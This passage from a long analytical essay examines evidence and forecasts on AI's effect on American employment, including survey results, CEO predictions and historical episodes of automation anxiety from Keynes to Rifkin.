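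There is also no comparison group of workers unaffected by AI. Spending on AI has helped create jobs in manufacturing, where exposure to AI is mostly low, and this widens the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs without displacing anyone. If people who can't find office work take other jobs instead, they may push down wages there, leaving the comparison group worse off than it would have been without AI.

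Employers' own explanations do little to show whether AI caused job losses. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, and a firm that is replacing staff with AI may not say so. Counts of AI layoffs also leave out people whom firms never hired, who account for the gap in the Stanford data.

Timing can also mislead researchers. If a firm stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, a study that compares the firm before and after it adopts AI would include the freeze in its baseline and underestimate the effect. But Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT appeared, a decline that is hard to attribute to generative AI.

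The Stanford regressions allow a rough estimate of how large an effect would have to be. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs one about 2.8 times its standard error. For the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed, this gives:

| Age group | Standard error | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
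| 22–25, no adjustments | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| 22–25, all three adjustments | 5.7 points | 16 points |
| 35–40, no adjustments | 3.1 points | 9 points |
| 35–40, all three adjustments | 5.0 points | 14 points |

If the most exposed fifth of occupations contains a fifth of American jobs, it employs about 33 million people. A 9-point effect on all of them would be almost 3 million jobs, or 1.8% of national employment. The estimate for workers aged 35 to 40 is almost exactly zero, with a 95% margin of about 6 points in either direction. If the same margin applied at every age, AI could have eliminated up to 2 million jobs in these occupations since late 2022 without the study detecting the loss. At the average pace implied by Goldman's ten-year estimate, employers would displace 2 million people in 16 months.

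A faster effect would become visible much sooner. If employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 2 points a year, it would take more than four years to reach the 9-point threshold, compared with about eleven months at 10 points a year. The Stanford group published its June data in August, so it could report such a gap soon after it appeared.

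## What economists and AI company leaders now predict for jobs

Published forecasts of AI's effect on American jobs range from no noticeable effect within a year to 20% unemployment by 2030. Part of that range comes from real disagreement, and the rest from forecasts that cover different years, measure different things or assume different amounts of progress in AI.

### The Karger survey

The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took eight hours on average to answer. Fewer than 3% of the 4,866 experts invited ended up in the results. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates. The researchers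 weighted the economists' answers because those who took part were less experienced and more likely to be European than those invited.

They used LEAP's three scenarios for the end of 2030. An ability counts as achieved only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but nobody has to be using it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
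| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person could | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Outperforming all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Respondents then forecast the economy under each scenario, and again with no assumption about AI. These are the median economist's answers:

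| Assumption | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 61.5% | 59.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Moderate progress | 60.7% | 57.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Rapid progress | 59.3% | 55.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| None | 61.0% | 58.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives 59.1% instead of 59.3% for labor force participation in 2030 under rapid progress. Participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.9% by October 2026, slightly faster than a steady decline to the economists' forecast of 61.0%.

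Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the forecast fall in labor force participation from 62% in February 2026 to 55%, or about 10 million jobs. Participation falls by 7.0 points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one, where they assume AI displaces few people. The difference of 4.2 points is 60% of the fall, or 11 million people in an adult population of 270 million. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office projects participation of about 62% in 2050, and against that baseline AI would account for the whole fall, or about 19 million people. Not all of them would have lost a job, since some respondents expected AI to make people rich enough to stop working.

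For 2050 under rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80% interval for labour force participation runs from 45.5% to 61%. This range reflects one typical economist's uncertainty and leaves out the disagreement between economists. When the researchers pooled everyone's distributions, they found a 14% chance of participation below 45%. At today's population, participation below 45% would mean at least 45 million fewer people in the labour force.

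### Why they expect so much AI to change so little

Economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet when they forecast growth without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, the median economist expected 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. To explain their forecasts, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Many expected AI to replace workers at first and new kinds of work to make up for the lost jobs later.

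Asked separately about adoption, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even with rapid progress, the median forecast was only 24%. Even if AI outperforms every paralegal, most will probably keep their jobs for the time being if three-quarters of working hours still involve no AI.

The dates of the questions also reduce the effect, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but the participation forecast is for the beginning of that year, when some of that AI might not exist yet. The forecasts for 2050 don't have this problem. Karger and colleagues also concede that respondents may have stayed too close to past values because the survey page prominently displayed historical data.

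The economists disagreed far more about the economy than about AI. Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the pooled forecasts by source. For labor force participation in 2050, 40% of the variance came from disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario. Only 0.2% came from disagreement about how likely each scenario was, and nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Tom Cunningham's review of growth forecasts in 2025 had concluded the opposite, that people disagree about AI and not about economics.

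The 0.2% figure is probably too low. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about the economy. "Rapid" can also mean anything from AI slightly better than in the moderate scenario to superintelligence, so two economists imagining different levels of AI would seem to disagree about its effects.

Still, a second sample supports the main finding. In February 2026, LEAP members answered a shorter version of the survey. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, but expected slightly higher participation in 2030 (61.4% compared with 61.0%). Even if this difference in probability is real, it should lower expected participation by only about 0.2 points, because the rapid and slow forecasts for 2030 are just 2.2 points apart.

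### Which parts of the scenarios AI has reached

AI has probably passed the slow scenario for software. METR's recent results suggest that the best models complete about 80% of self-contained tasks that take a skilled person a working day, while that scenario requires only half. The moderate scenario requires them to complete almost all five-day jobs, but the same results suggest they complete about 50%. In July, the best model matched a professional on only 16% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though most of the index's 23 fields are unrelated to software.

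Progress in research is more uneven. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to months or days. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but no model has met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own research staff. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British government study, likewise describes today's systems as highly autonomous but better than experts only in some domains.

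None of these tests involves robots, which the moderate and rapid scenarios both require. Respondents had to choose the best overall match, so AI in 2030 could be far ahead of the moderate scenario in office work, behind it in physical work, and still count as moderate. Most respondents who departed from the written scenarios expected this mixture. With four years to go, the 39% that economists gave the slow scenario looks too high, but the evidence for the rapid scenario still comes from only a few kinds of mental work.

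### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

Dario Amodei's forecast is the best known and the most alarming. In an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026.

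Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May, when he made his remark about everyone doing the last 10% of a job, he was more optimistic and invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it.

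A month later Amodei was pessimistic again. In a June essay, he wrote that large and lasting job losses were quite possible even if governments and companies tried to soften the impact, and that they might be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so widely, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). The same article cites Business Insider as reporting that AI executives had begun to talk more about productivity and less about unemployment as their companies prepared to go public. Amodei's essay went against that trend, so a wish to reassure investors can't fully explain his changes of emphasis.

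The May 2025 figures are still the ones to score, because the later statements mostly describe how job losses would come about and how long they would last. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported a five-year warning from Amodei on 25 November 2026. The five years should still be counted from May 2025, because the forecast could never fail if they restarted with every such report.

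The low end of Amodei's range, 10% unemployment, is hard to reach without both heavy displacement and a collapse in hiring. At that rate, about 17 million Americans would be looking for work, 10 million more than in October 2026. By the flow formula used earlier, employers would have to displace about 3 million extra people a month to get there, or 600,000 a month if unemployed people also found jobs at half the usual rate.

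If unemployment stays below 10% through May 2030, that part of Amodei's forecast will have failed. A rate above 10% would not be enough to confirm it, because unemployment reached 10% after the 2008 financial crisis without AI. Unemployment would also have to rise most in the occupations where AI does the most work, and those jobs would have to stay lost once output recovered. Even if the forecast clearly failed, we would not know exactly how wrong he had been, because "could" might mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

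No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The nearest measure is the Stanford researchers' estimate of the employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. The gap widened by four points in eleven months, reaching 19% in June 2026. At that rate it would be about 36% in May 2030, which is less than half, and it overstates the number of jobs destroyed.

Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas made a more cautious forecast with much more confidence. Fortune (2025) reported in June that he considered a "drop in white-collar workers" almost guaranteed within two to five years, even if AI stopped improving. He did not say how large the drop would be. The Burning Glass Institute already counts 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023, so a small further decline would make his forecast correct, but it would be very little evidence about AI.

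Anthropic's researchers have also published a conditional estimate. *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?* (Jassem, 2026) reports that AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs in four years. The Karger survey's white-collar category, business and analytical jobs, covers about 35 million people, or about a fifth of the labour force. Losing one in five of those jobs would put 7 million people out of work. If they all kept looking for work and none found it, unemployment would be about 8%, still below Amodei's range. A broader definition of white-collar work would give a higher figure.

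### Forecasts for the next year, and for longer

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". Lichtenberg reports that McCrory again found no relative rise in unemployment in exposed jobs, as he had in March, this time using newer data. McCrory also found no occupation in which people use Claude for every task. His forecast runs to July 2027, but testing it requires a number for "noticeably". A reasonable test would be whether unemployment rises by at least half a percentage point more in the most exposed jobs than in other jobs.

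The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, sponsored a survey of 120 economists and labour-market experts in the same month. On average, they expected unemployment of 4.4% both at the end of 2026 and in June 2027. The most optimistic quarter of respondents expected about 4% by June 2027, and the most pessimistic quarter about 4.7%. November's rate of 4.0% is already at the optimistic end of that range. Of those surveyed, 52% expected AI to reduce employment at least slightly over the year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. They also disagreed about which occupation would be most affected, and software development ranked high among both the expected losers and the expected winners.

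In a May 2026 poll described by Chicago Booth Review, the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. With answers weighted by confidence, fewer than 10% agreed that it would, a quarter disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain.

Berger's main forecast is that there will be no persistent mass unemployment. He also expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment, and AI to transform occupations one after another, sometimes quickly, over years and probably decades. He advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own. His main forecast has no end date, so it can never be confirmed, but more than five years of unemployment as high as in 2009–13, with AI as the main cause, would count against it.

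| Forecast | Size | Period | Probability or spread | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | Unemployment 5.0%, participation 61.0% | 2030 | 80% intervals: 3.0–7.8% and 57.3–65.0% | None |
| The same | Unemployment 6.0%, participation 59.3% | 2030 | 80% intervals: 3.5–9.9% and 54.7–62.3% | Rapid progress, given a 14% chance |
| The same | Unemployment 6.0%, participation 55.0% | 2050 | 80% intervals: 3.2–10.7% and 45.5–61.0% | Rapid progress by 2030 |
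| Amodei | Unemployment 10–20%, half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost | May 2026 to May 2030 | "Could" | None |
| Douglas | Fewer white-collar workers | Mid-2027 to mid-2030 | "Almost guaranteed" | Even if AI stops improving |
| McCrory | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | To July 2027 | None given | None |
| Indeed Hiring Lab panel | Unemployment 4.4% | June 2027 | Middle half of panel: about 4.0–4.7% | None |
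| Clark Center poll | Substantial rise in unemployment | To May 2036 | Under 10% of panel agreed | None |
| Berger | No mass unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 that lasts longer | No end date | "Reasonably confident" | None |

### Which forecasts really disagree

McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts could both come true, although Lichtenberg presents McCrory's analysis as a rebuttal of Amodei. If unemployment is still low in July 2027, the period Amodei's forecast covers will have almost three years left. McCrory's evidence counts against the idea that AI is already replacing office workers on a large scale, but unemployment figures leave out many of the young people firms never hired.

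The Indeed panel's split over AI is also compatible with its mild forecast for unemployment, because a majority can expect AI to reduce employment only slightly. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over a decade, but that figure includes people who later find other jobs. If most of them do, the estimate is consistent with the Karger economists' forecast of 5% unemployment.

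Amodei's June essay treats lasting job loss as quite possible, while Berger expects the supply of workers and the demand for them to stay reasonably well matched. This disagreement was not clear in 2025, because two years of 10% unemployment would have satisfied Amodei's forecast at the time without counting as persistent.

Douglas and the Karger economists disagree outright about white-collar jobs. AI company leaders mostly worry about office jobs, but with slow AI progress, the median economist expected white-collar jobs to grow slightly as a share of the labour force, from 20.4% in 2025 to 21% in 2030. With rapid progress, the median economist expected that share to still be 20% in 2050, and the share in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall to a record low of 8%. The economists' views on which occupations would grow were also unrelated to AI exposure scores, the measure used in most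 research on young workers.

The gap between the Karger economists' forecasts and Amodei's is large. A lognormal curve (a bell curve stretched towards high values) fitted to the median economist's forecast for unemployment in 2030 gives about a 2% chance of a rate of 10% or more. The same method gives 4% for the AI experts and 6% for the superforecasters. A spike to that level in any month before May 2030 would also fulfil Amodei's prediction, so the comparable probabilities are somewhat higher. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' probability rises to about 10%.

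Economists and AI company leaders are closer than their unemployment forecasts alone make them look. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected 6% unemployment in 2030, but also labor force participation 2.2 points lower than under slow progress. If everyone behind that difference were looking for work, unemployment would be 9.4%, close to the bottom of Amodei's range. The same calculation gives 12.7% for 2050. These are upper estimates, because some of those people would have stopped working by choice. Much of the gap between Amodei and the median economist comes from how likely they think rapid progress is. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2027, while the economists gave their rapid scenario a 14% chance by the end of 2030.

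## Predictions of mass unemployment from 1930 to 1995

Nobody can conclusively judge Amodei's forecast before 2030. Older predictions that machines would put millions of people out of work are easier to judge because employment records show what happened next.

### Keynes and the Depression

People feared that machines would take their jobs even before the Depression began. Portside's *The Future of Work, a History* cites a *New York Times* headline from February 1928, "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", when American unemployment was only 4.2%. By 1933 unemployment was about 25%, and many people thought that factories could now make more than anyone would buy. Franklin Roosevelt suggested during his 1932 campaign that the country's industrial plant might be "overbuilt".

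The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), which he first gave as a talk in 1928 and published in October 1930. He used the term for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He also blamed the banking system for keeping interest rates too high, so he did not see machines as the sole cause of the slump.

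In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high by 2030 if there were no major wars and no large rise in population. So little work would be left that people might share it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes was right that the unemployment was temporary, though it took a war to end it. American unemployment was about 1% in 1944, and the British rate was usually below 3% for the next 25 years. British output per head has already risen more than fourfold. But he was badly wrong about working hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that they stopped falling in the 1980s, and a full-time week is still more than twice as long as he expected.

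### Wiener's letter to the car workers' union

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped found cybernetics, the study of machines that correct themselves using feedback. He refused to advise a large company on automatic controls because he expected the resulting unemployment to be "disastrous". In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, dated 13 August 1949, Wiener (1949) told the head of the United Auto Workers how a cheap computer connected to sensors and motors could run an assembly line without employees. He guessed that a crisis would come in "some ten to twenty years", or between 1959 and 1969, but thought it might come within two years if a war forced employers to replace workers who had joined the armed forces.

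The Korean War began ten months later, and by 1953 American unemployment was down to 2.9%. It did rise during Wiener's longer period, peaking at 7.1% in May 1961 according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. But by early 1969 the rate was 3.3%. According to The American Interest, Wiener had gone further in a 1950 book, predicting unemployment that would make even the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

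Wiener's understanding of the technology was much better than his forecast. Portside describes a Ford engine plant in Ohio where automatic machine tools cut the labour needed by 90%. Reuther used his union's power to keep displaced workers employed elsewhere at Ford. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts the first wave of losses at more than a million factory jobs, 160,000 of them held by members of Reuther's union, but national employment kept growing.

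Time's *Come the Revolution* reports a more precise forecast by Gulick, a speaker at a dinner for Wiener, that intelligent machines would replace 7.5 million American workers in ten years. This could have come true without mass unemployment if enough of those workers had found other jobs.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

After the Korean War, unemployment at each business cycle peak was higher than at the previous one. In February 1961, near the end of a ten-month recession, "The Automation Jobless" in *Time* magazine reported that 5.4 million Americans were out of work and that many experts feared automation would stop the economy from creating enough new jobs. In May, President Kennedy asked Congress to fund retraining for several hundred thousand workers over four years.

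The most radical warning came three years later, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, wrote to President Johnson on 22 March. It argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, let industry produce almost without limit while using less and less labour. The committee concluded that jobs could no longer distribute income and that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income. Without such policies, it expected "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

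The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official count, which left out those who had stopped looking. It said private industry had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". The committee concluded that the private sector would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if computers now spread to services as well. It set no date, arguing that "no responsible observer would attempt to describe the exact pace" of the change.

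Private employers then added more than 9 million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The years from 1957 to 1962 had been a poor guide because they included two recessions. The committee had also written that unemployment among black Americans could not be expected to fall substantially. The unemployment rate for non-white workers fell from 9.8% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, but was still about twice the rate for white workers.

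### Weak demand or structural change

Economists at the time agreed that unemployment was too high but disagreed about why. Structuralists blamed lasting changes in the economy, above all automation. Charles Killingsworth, a leading structuralist, looked back on the dispute in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979). He had argued that technology and the growth of fields such as health and education had "twisted" the demand for labour away from people with little schooling and towards the well educated. In his view, if the government simply increased spending power, employers would run short of skilled workers and prices would rise before unemployment fell to 4%. Ben Seligman, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, made the related point in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for displaced,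 young and unskilled workers.

The other side, sometimes called expansionists, blamed weak demand. Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers argued that tax revenue grew faster than government spending during each recovery, which took money out of the economy and ended the recovery too soon. The council promised that a large tax cut, eventually $13 billion, would bring unemployment down to 4% and help the least employable most. A critic in The New York Review of Books added that the structuralists relied too much on striking examples, since printing and coal mining could lose many jobs without affecting the national total.

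The first statistical test favoured the expansionists. A 1961 study for Congress, mainly by Edward Kalachek, used data from 1948 to 1957 to predict how much unemployment should have risen among blue-collar workers and in goods-producing industries. The actual rise was smaller. Killingsworth objected that Kalachek had tested a claim nobody had made, namely that structural change had suddenly sped up in mid-1957 while demand remained adequate.

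Johnson (1964) had proposed a national commission on automation in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, two weeks before the Triple Revolution letter. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress that August. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the head of IBM. They published their findings in February 1966 as *Technology and the American Economy*.

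The commission explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. To keep the rate steady, output has to grow by

growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours worked.

The commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8% a year over the following five years and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by 0.3–0.4%. Output would have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 output had grown by only 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

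The commission concluded that persistent unemployment "was not the result of accelerated technological progress", and that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its figures imply that output per hour grew by only about 2% a year from 1953 to 1960, whereas a wave of automation should have pushed growth above the postwar trend of 2.8%. The slow growth is imperfect evidence against such a wave, because weak demand also holds productivity down, and the commission itself described productivity growth in the late 1950s as unusually fast.

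The figures on education are more convincing. During 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with no more than eight years of schooling, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If the structuralists had been right, extra demand should have done little for the first group. The commission compared the labour market to a queue from which employers hire starting at the front. Education affects a worker's place in the queue, and demand determines how far back employers reach.

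Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress created the commission, 4.0% when it finished its report and 3.3% at its low point in early 1969. Many economists considered the argument settled. Killingsworth did not, and attributed 1.6 points of the 2.1-point fall since early 1964 to other causes:

| Cause | Reduction in unemployment by 1969 |
|---|---|
| The Vietnam draft, and young men who enrolled in college because of it | 0.9 points |
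| Larger government work programmes, whose participants now counted as employed | 0.5 points |
| Changes to the official definitions in 1967 | 0.2 points |

By this estimate, the tax cut alone would have left unemployment at about 4.9%. The timing weakens his argument, because unemployment had fallen by 1.3 points by the end of 1965, when the American build-up in Vietnam had only just begun and the 1967 changes had not yet happened. He also pointed out that defence industries provided about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. But those jobs existed because the government was spending more, which is how the expansionists expected unemployment to fall.

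The commission was too optimistic about what governments would do. Its projections for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment and 88.7 million people employed. After the recession of 1973–75, the actual figures were 8.5% and about 86 million. By July 1978, with unemployment at 5.7%, the new head of the Council of Economic Advisers was recommending policies aimed at structural problems. Killingsworth saw this as vindication, although the return of high unemployment after a deep recession doesn't show that automation caused the unemployment.

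### The British alarm over microprocessors

In 1978 a BBC documentary, *Now the Chips Are Down*, introduced British viewers to the microprocessor and its possible effects on their jobs. According to Pessimists Archive, the prime minister, James Callaghan, asked a think tank to investigate. The union leader Clive Jenkins and his colleague Barrie Sherman published *The Collapse of Work* in 1979.

Mass unemployment did arrive, with the British rate rising from about 5% in 1979 to nearly 12% in 1984. But the rise began in a severe recession, when high interest rates and a strong pound made it hard for manufacturers to export. Employers closed whole steelworks and textile mills, whereas replacing the workers with microprocessors would have kept the plants open. By 2000, British firms used far more microprocessors and unemployment was back to about 5%, though someone who lost a factory job at 45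 in 1980 would have been 65 by then.

### Leontief's horses and Rifkin's workless world

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, made the most careful argument that earlier experience might mislead. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used the replacement of horses by tractors as an example. According to a 1982 passage in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he expected a break with the past because machines had replaced human muscle, but electronics would replace the work of the nervous system, in offices as well as factories.

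He set out the full argument in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that displaced workers can't count on finding work elsewhere, any more than horses could when tractors and lorries took over. In his view, lower wages only delay the change, just as smaller oat rations would have delayed the tractor, because machines keep improving and people can't live on nothing.

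Leontief also explained why the losses might not show up in employment figures at first. As people grow richer, they spend more on services, so service jobs increase even while computers eliminate some of them. He expected this shift to slow once services made up "60, 70, or even 90%" of output, after which job losses would exceed gains. He did not say when that would happen or how high unemployment would go. He proposed shorter working hours and additional income from the government.

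American unemployment fell from an average of 9.6% in 1983 to 4.0% in 2000, while employment rose from about 101 million people to 137 million. Services provided 59% of jobs in 1964 and provide more than 80% now, so most of Leontief's range has passed without the reversal he expected. These figures are weaker evidence against the comparison with horses. Horses were useful mainly for their strength, but a displaced typist could learn work that computers could not do. Leontief's conclusion depends on machines becoming able to do nearly all such work, and in 2000 they were still far from able to.

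The American writer Jeremy Rifkin was less careful in *The End of Work* (1995), predicting a "workless world" and a "post-market era". He counted more than 90 million of 124 million American jobs as potentially vulnerable to machines, but did not say by what year they would disappear. His count resembled a modern exposure score more than a forecast of job losses. Over the next five years, unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.0% and employment grew by about 12 million.

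### Farm workers and British wages

Farming has lost a larger share of its jobs to technology than almost any other major industry, but it lost them slowly. Route Fifty's *Automation Presents Workforce Challenges—and Opportunities* (2018) cites the economist John Schmitt, who puts farming's share of American workers at 73.7% in 1810 and 40% by the end of the century. Total employment grew tenfold over the same period, so the number of farm workers must have risen more than fivefold. According to The Economist, farming's share of England's labour force has declined steadily since the sixteenth century without ever collapsing.

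The number of American farm workers fell sharply only later. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress counted 8.2 million in 1947 and 4.8 million in 1964. Output per hour on farms grew by 5.7% a year, but farm output grew by only 1.4%, since people eat little more when food gets cheaper. Even then, farms lost 200,000 jobs a year, or about 0.3% of all American jobs.

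Technology may have hurt wages more than employment. Between 1790 and 1840, as factories and steam engines spread, British wages barely rose after inflation. Historians call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described Manchester's slums in the 1840s. But the number of people in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment was mostly modest. In a summary of their research for LSE, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth report little sign of widespread long-term idleness and many complaints about long hours and child labour.

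Historians disagree about the cause. Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. In his account, the new machinery made capital scarce and valuable, so its owners received most of the gains until investment caught up.

The Economist disputes this. Wages had grown just as slowly in the 50 years before the pause. Steam power spread so gradually that in 1830 Britain used only about 160,000 horsepower of it, as much as 1,000 modern cars, so there were few gains to share among a fast-growing population. How fast wages grew also depends on the price index used. If a weaver's wage and the price of bread both rise by 20% while the price of cloth stays the same, the wage buys a fifth more cloth but no more bread. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages grew noticeably faster, which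 suggests that employers were not keeping an unusual share of the gains. On this view, workers were poor because wars and tariffs on imported grain had made food expensive.

This is a good defence of the employers, but the pause was still real for workers, who had to buy bread. Allen and The Economist also measure wages differently, and how much machines appear to be to blame depends largely on which measure is used.

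### People who lost while the totals rose

The 1966 commission found that technology had not caused general unemployment, but it still described severe local damage. American coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and the miners often lived in places with no other employer. Farm machinery pushed many black workers out of the rural South. They reached the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have done, and many went from rural poverty to living in an urban ghetto.

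Later losses were larger and lasted longer. Akst's *Automation Anxiety* cites research by Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% between 1969 and 2009, after inflation, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. The choice of years exaggerates the decline, because 1969 was a boom year and 2009 was a year of deep recession. Foreign competition also caused part of the decline. But the share of men outside the formal labour force, whom the unemployment rate doesn't count, also tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%.

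### How the predictions went wrong

| Prediction | Date given | What unemployment did | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Temporary; fifteen-hour week by about 2030 | Very low after the war | Missed demand, for working hours only |
| Wiener, 1949 | 1959–69, sooner in a war | 7.1% in 1961, 3.3% in 1969 | Wrong speed, missed new work |
| Triple Revolution, 1964 | None | 5.4% in 1964, 3.3% in 1969 | Recession taken for a trend, missed demand |
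| British alarm, 1978–79 | No agreed date | About 5% in 1979, 12% in 1984, 5% in 2000 | Missed new work; a recession then seemed to prove it right |
| Leontief, 1983 | None | 9.6% in 1983, 4.0% in 2000 | No date, probably wrong speed |
| Rifkin, 1995 | None | 5.6% in 1995, 4.0% in 2000 | No date, missed new work |

When forecasters misjudged the speed of automation, they had usually treated a working machine as one that employers had already bought. The commission's researchers looked at 20 major innovations and found that those from after 1945 took an average of 14 years to get from discovery to the market. The commission thought a large economic effect might take another five years. By the mid-1960s the United States had only about 16,000 computers. The American Interest reports that the commission also surveyed the country's 36 largest industries, and that 16 were unlikely to see any automation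 in the next decade. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, but few other manufacturers wanted such an expensive and unproven machine while labour was plentiful.

The economist Robert Heilbroner made the error about demand most explicitly. In the mid-1960s, Herbert Simon predicted that the average American family would have an income of $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner calculated that at the same growth rate it would reach $56,000 by 2025, and doubted that families could find enough to spend it on. Simon replied that they would find something. Incomes grew much more slowly than Simon expected, so the average family has not reached that level, but so far there is no sign of a limit to demand.

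New jobs are harder to foresee than job losses. Mokyr and his colleagues argue that pessimists consider better ways of making existing products but overlook products that don't exist yet. Wiener could describe the automatic assembly line in detail in 1949, but he could hardly have listed the jobs that depend on personal computers. The consultancy McKinsey later estimated that they had created 16 million more American jobs than they eliminated.

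Mistaking a recession for a trend is the easiest of these errors to understand. Unemployment was high or had recently been high when Keynes, the Triple Revolution group and Leontief wrote. In 1955, when the economy was growing, President Eisenhower dismissed fears of automation as groundless. But if Briggs is right that firms automate most during recessions, some jobs lost in a recession never return, and the pessimists' mistake was to expect losses to continue at the same rate after the economy recovered.

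A prediction without a date can't be proven wrong, and it doesn't help anyone decide when to prepare. Wiener guessed ten to twenty years, and it was clear by 1969 that he was wrong. Leontief gave no date, so his argument could still prove correct decades later, and the good employment figures since 1983 would not count against it.

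## Predictions for particular occupations, and what the whole record proves

Predictions about a single occupation are easier to check than predictions about the whole economy, because government surveys regularly count the people in most occupations. The best-known predictions of this kind are in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. It put 47% of American jobs at high risk.

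### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

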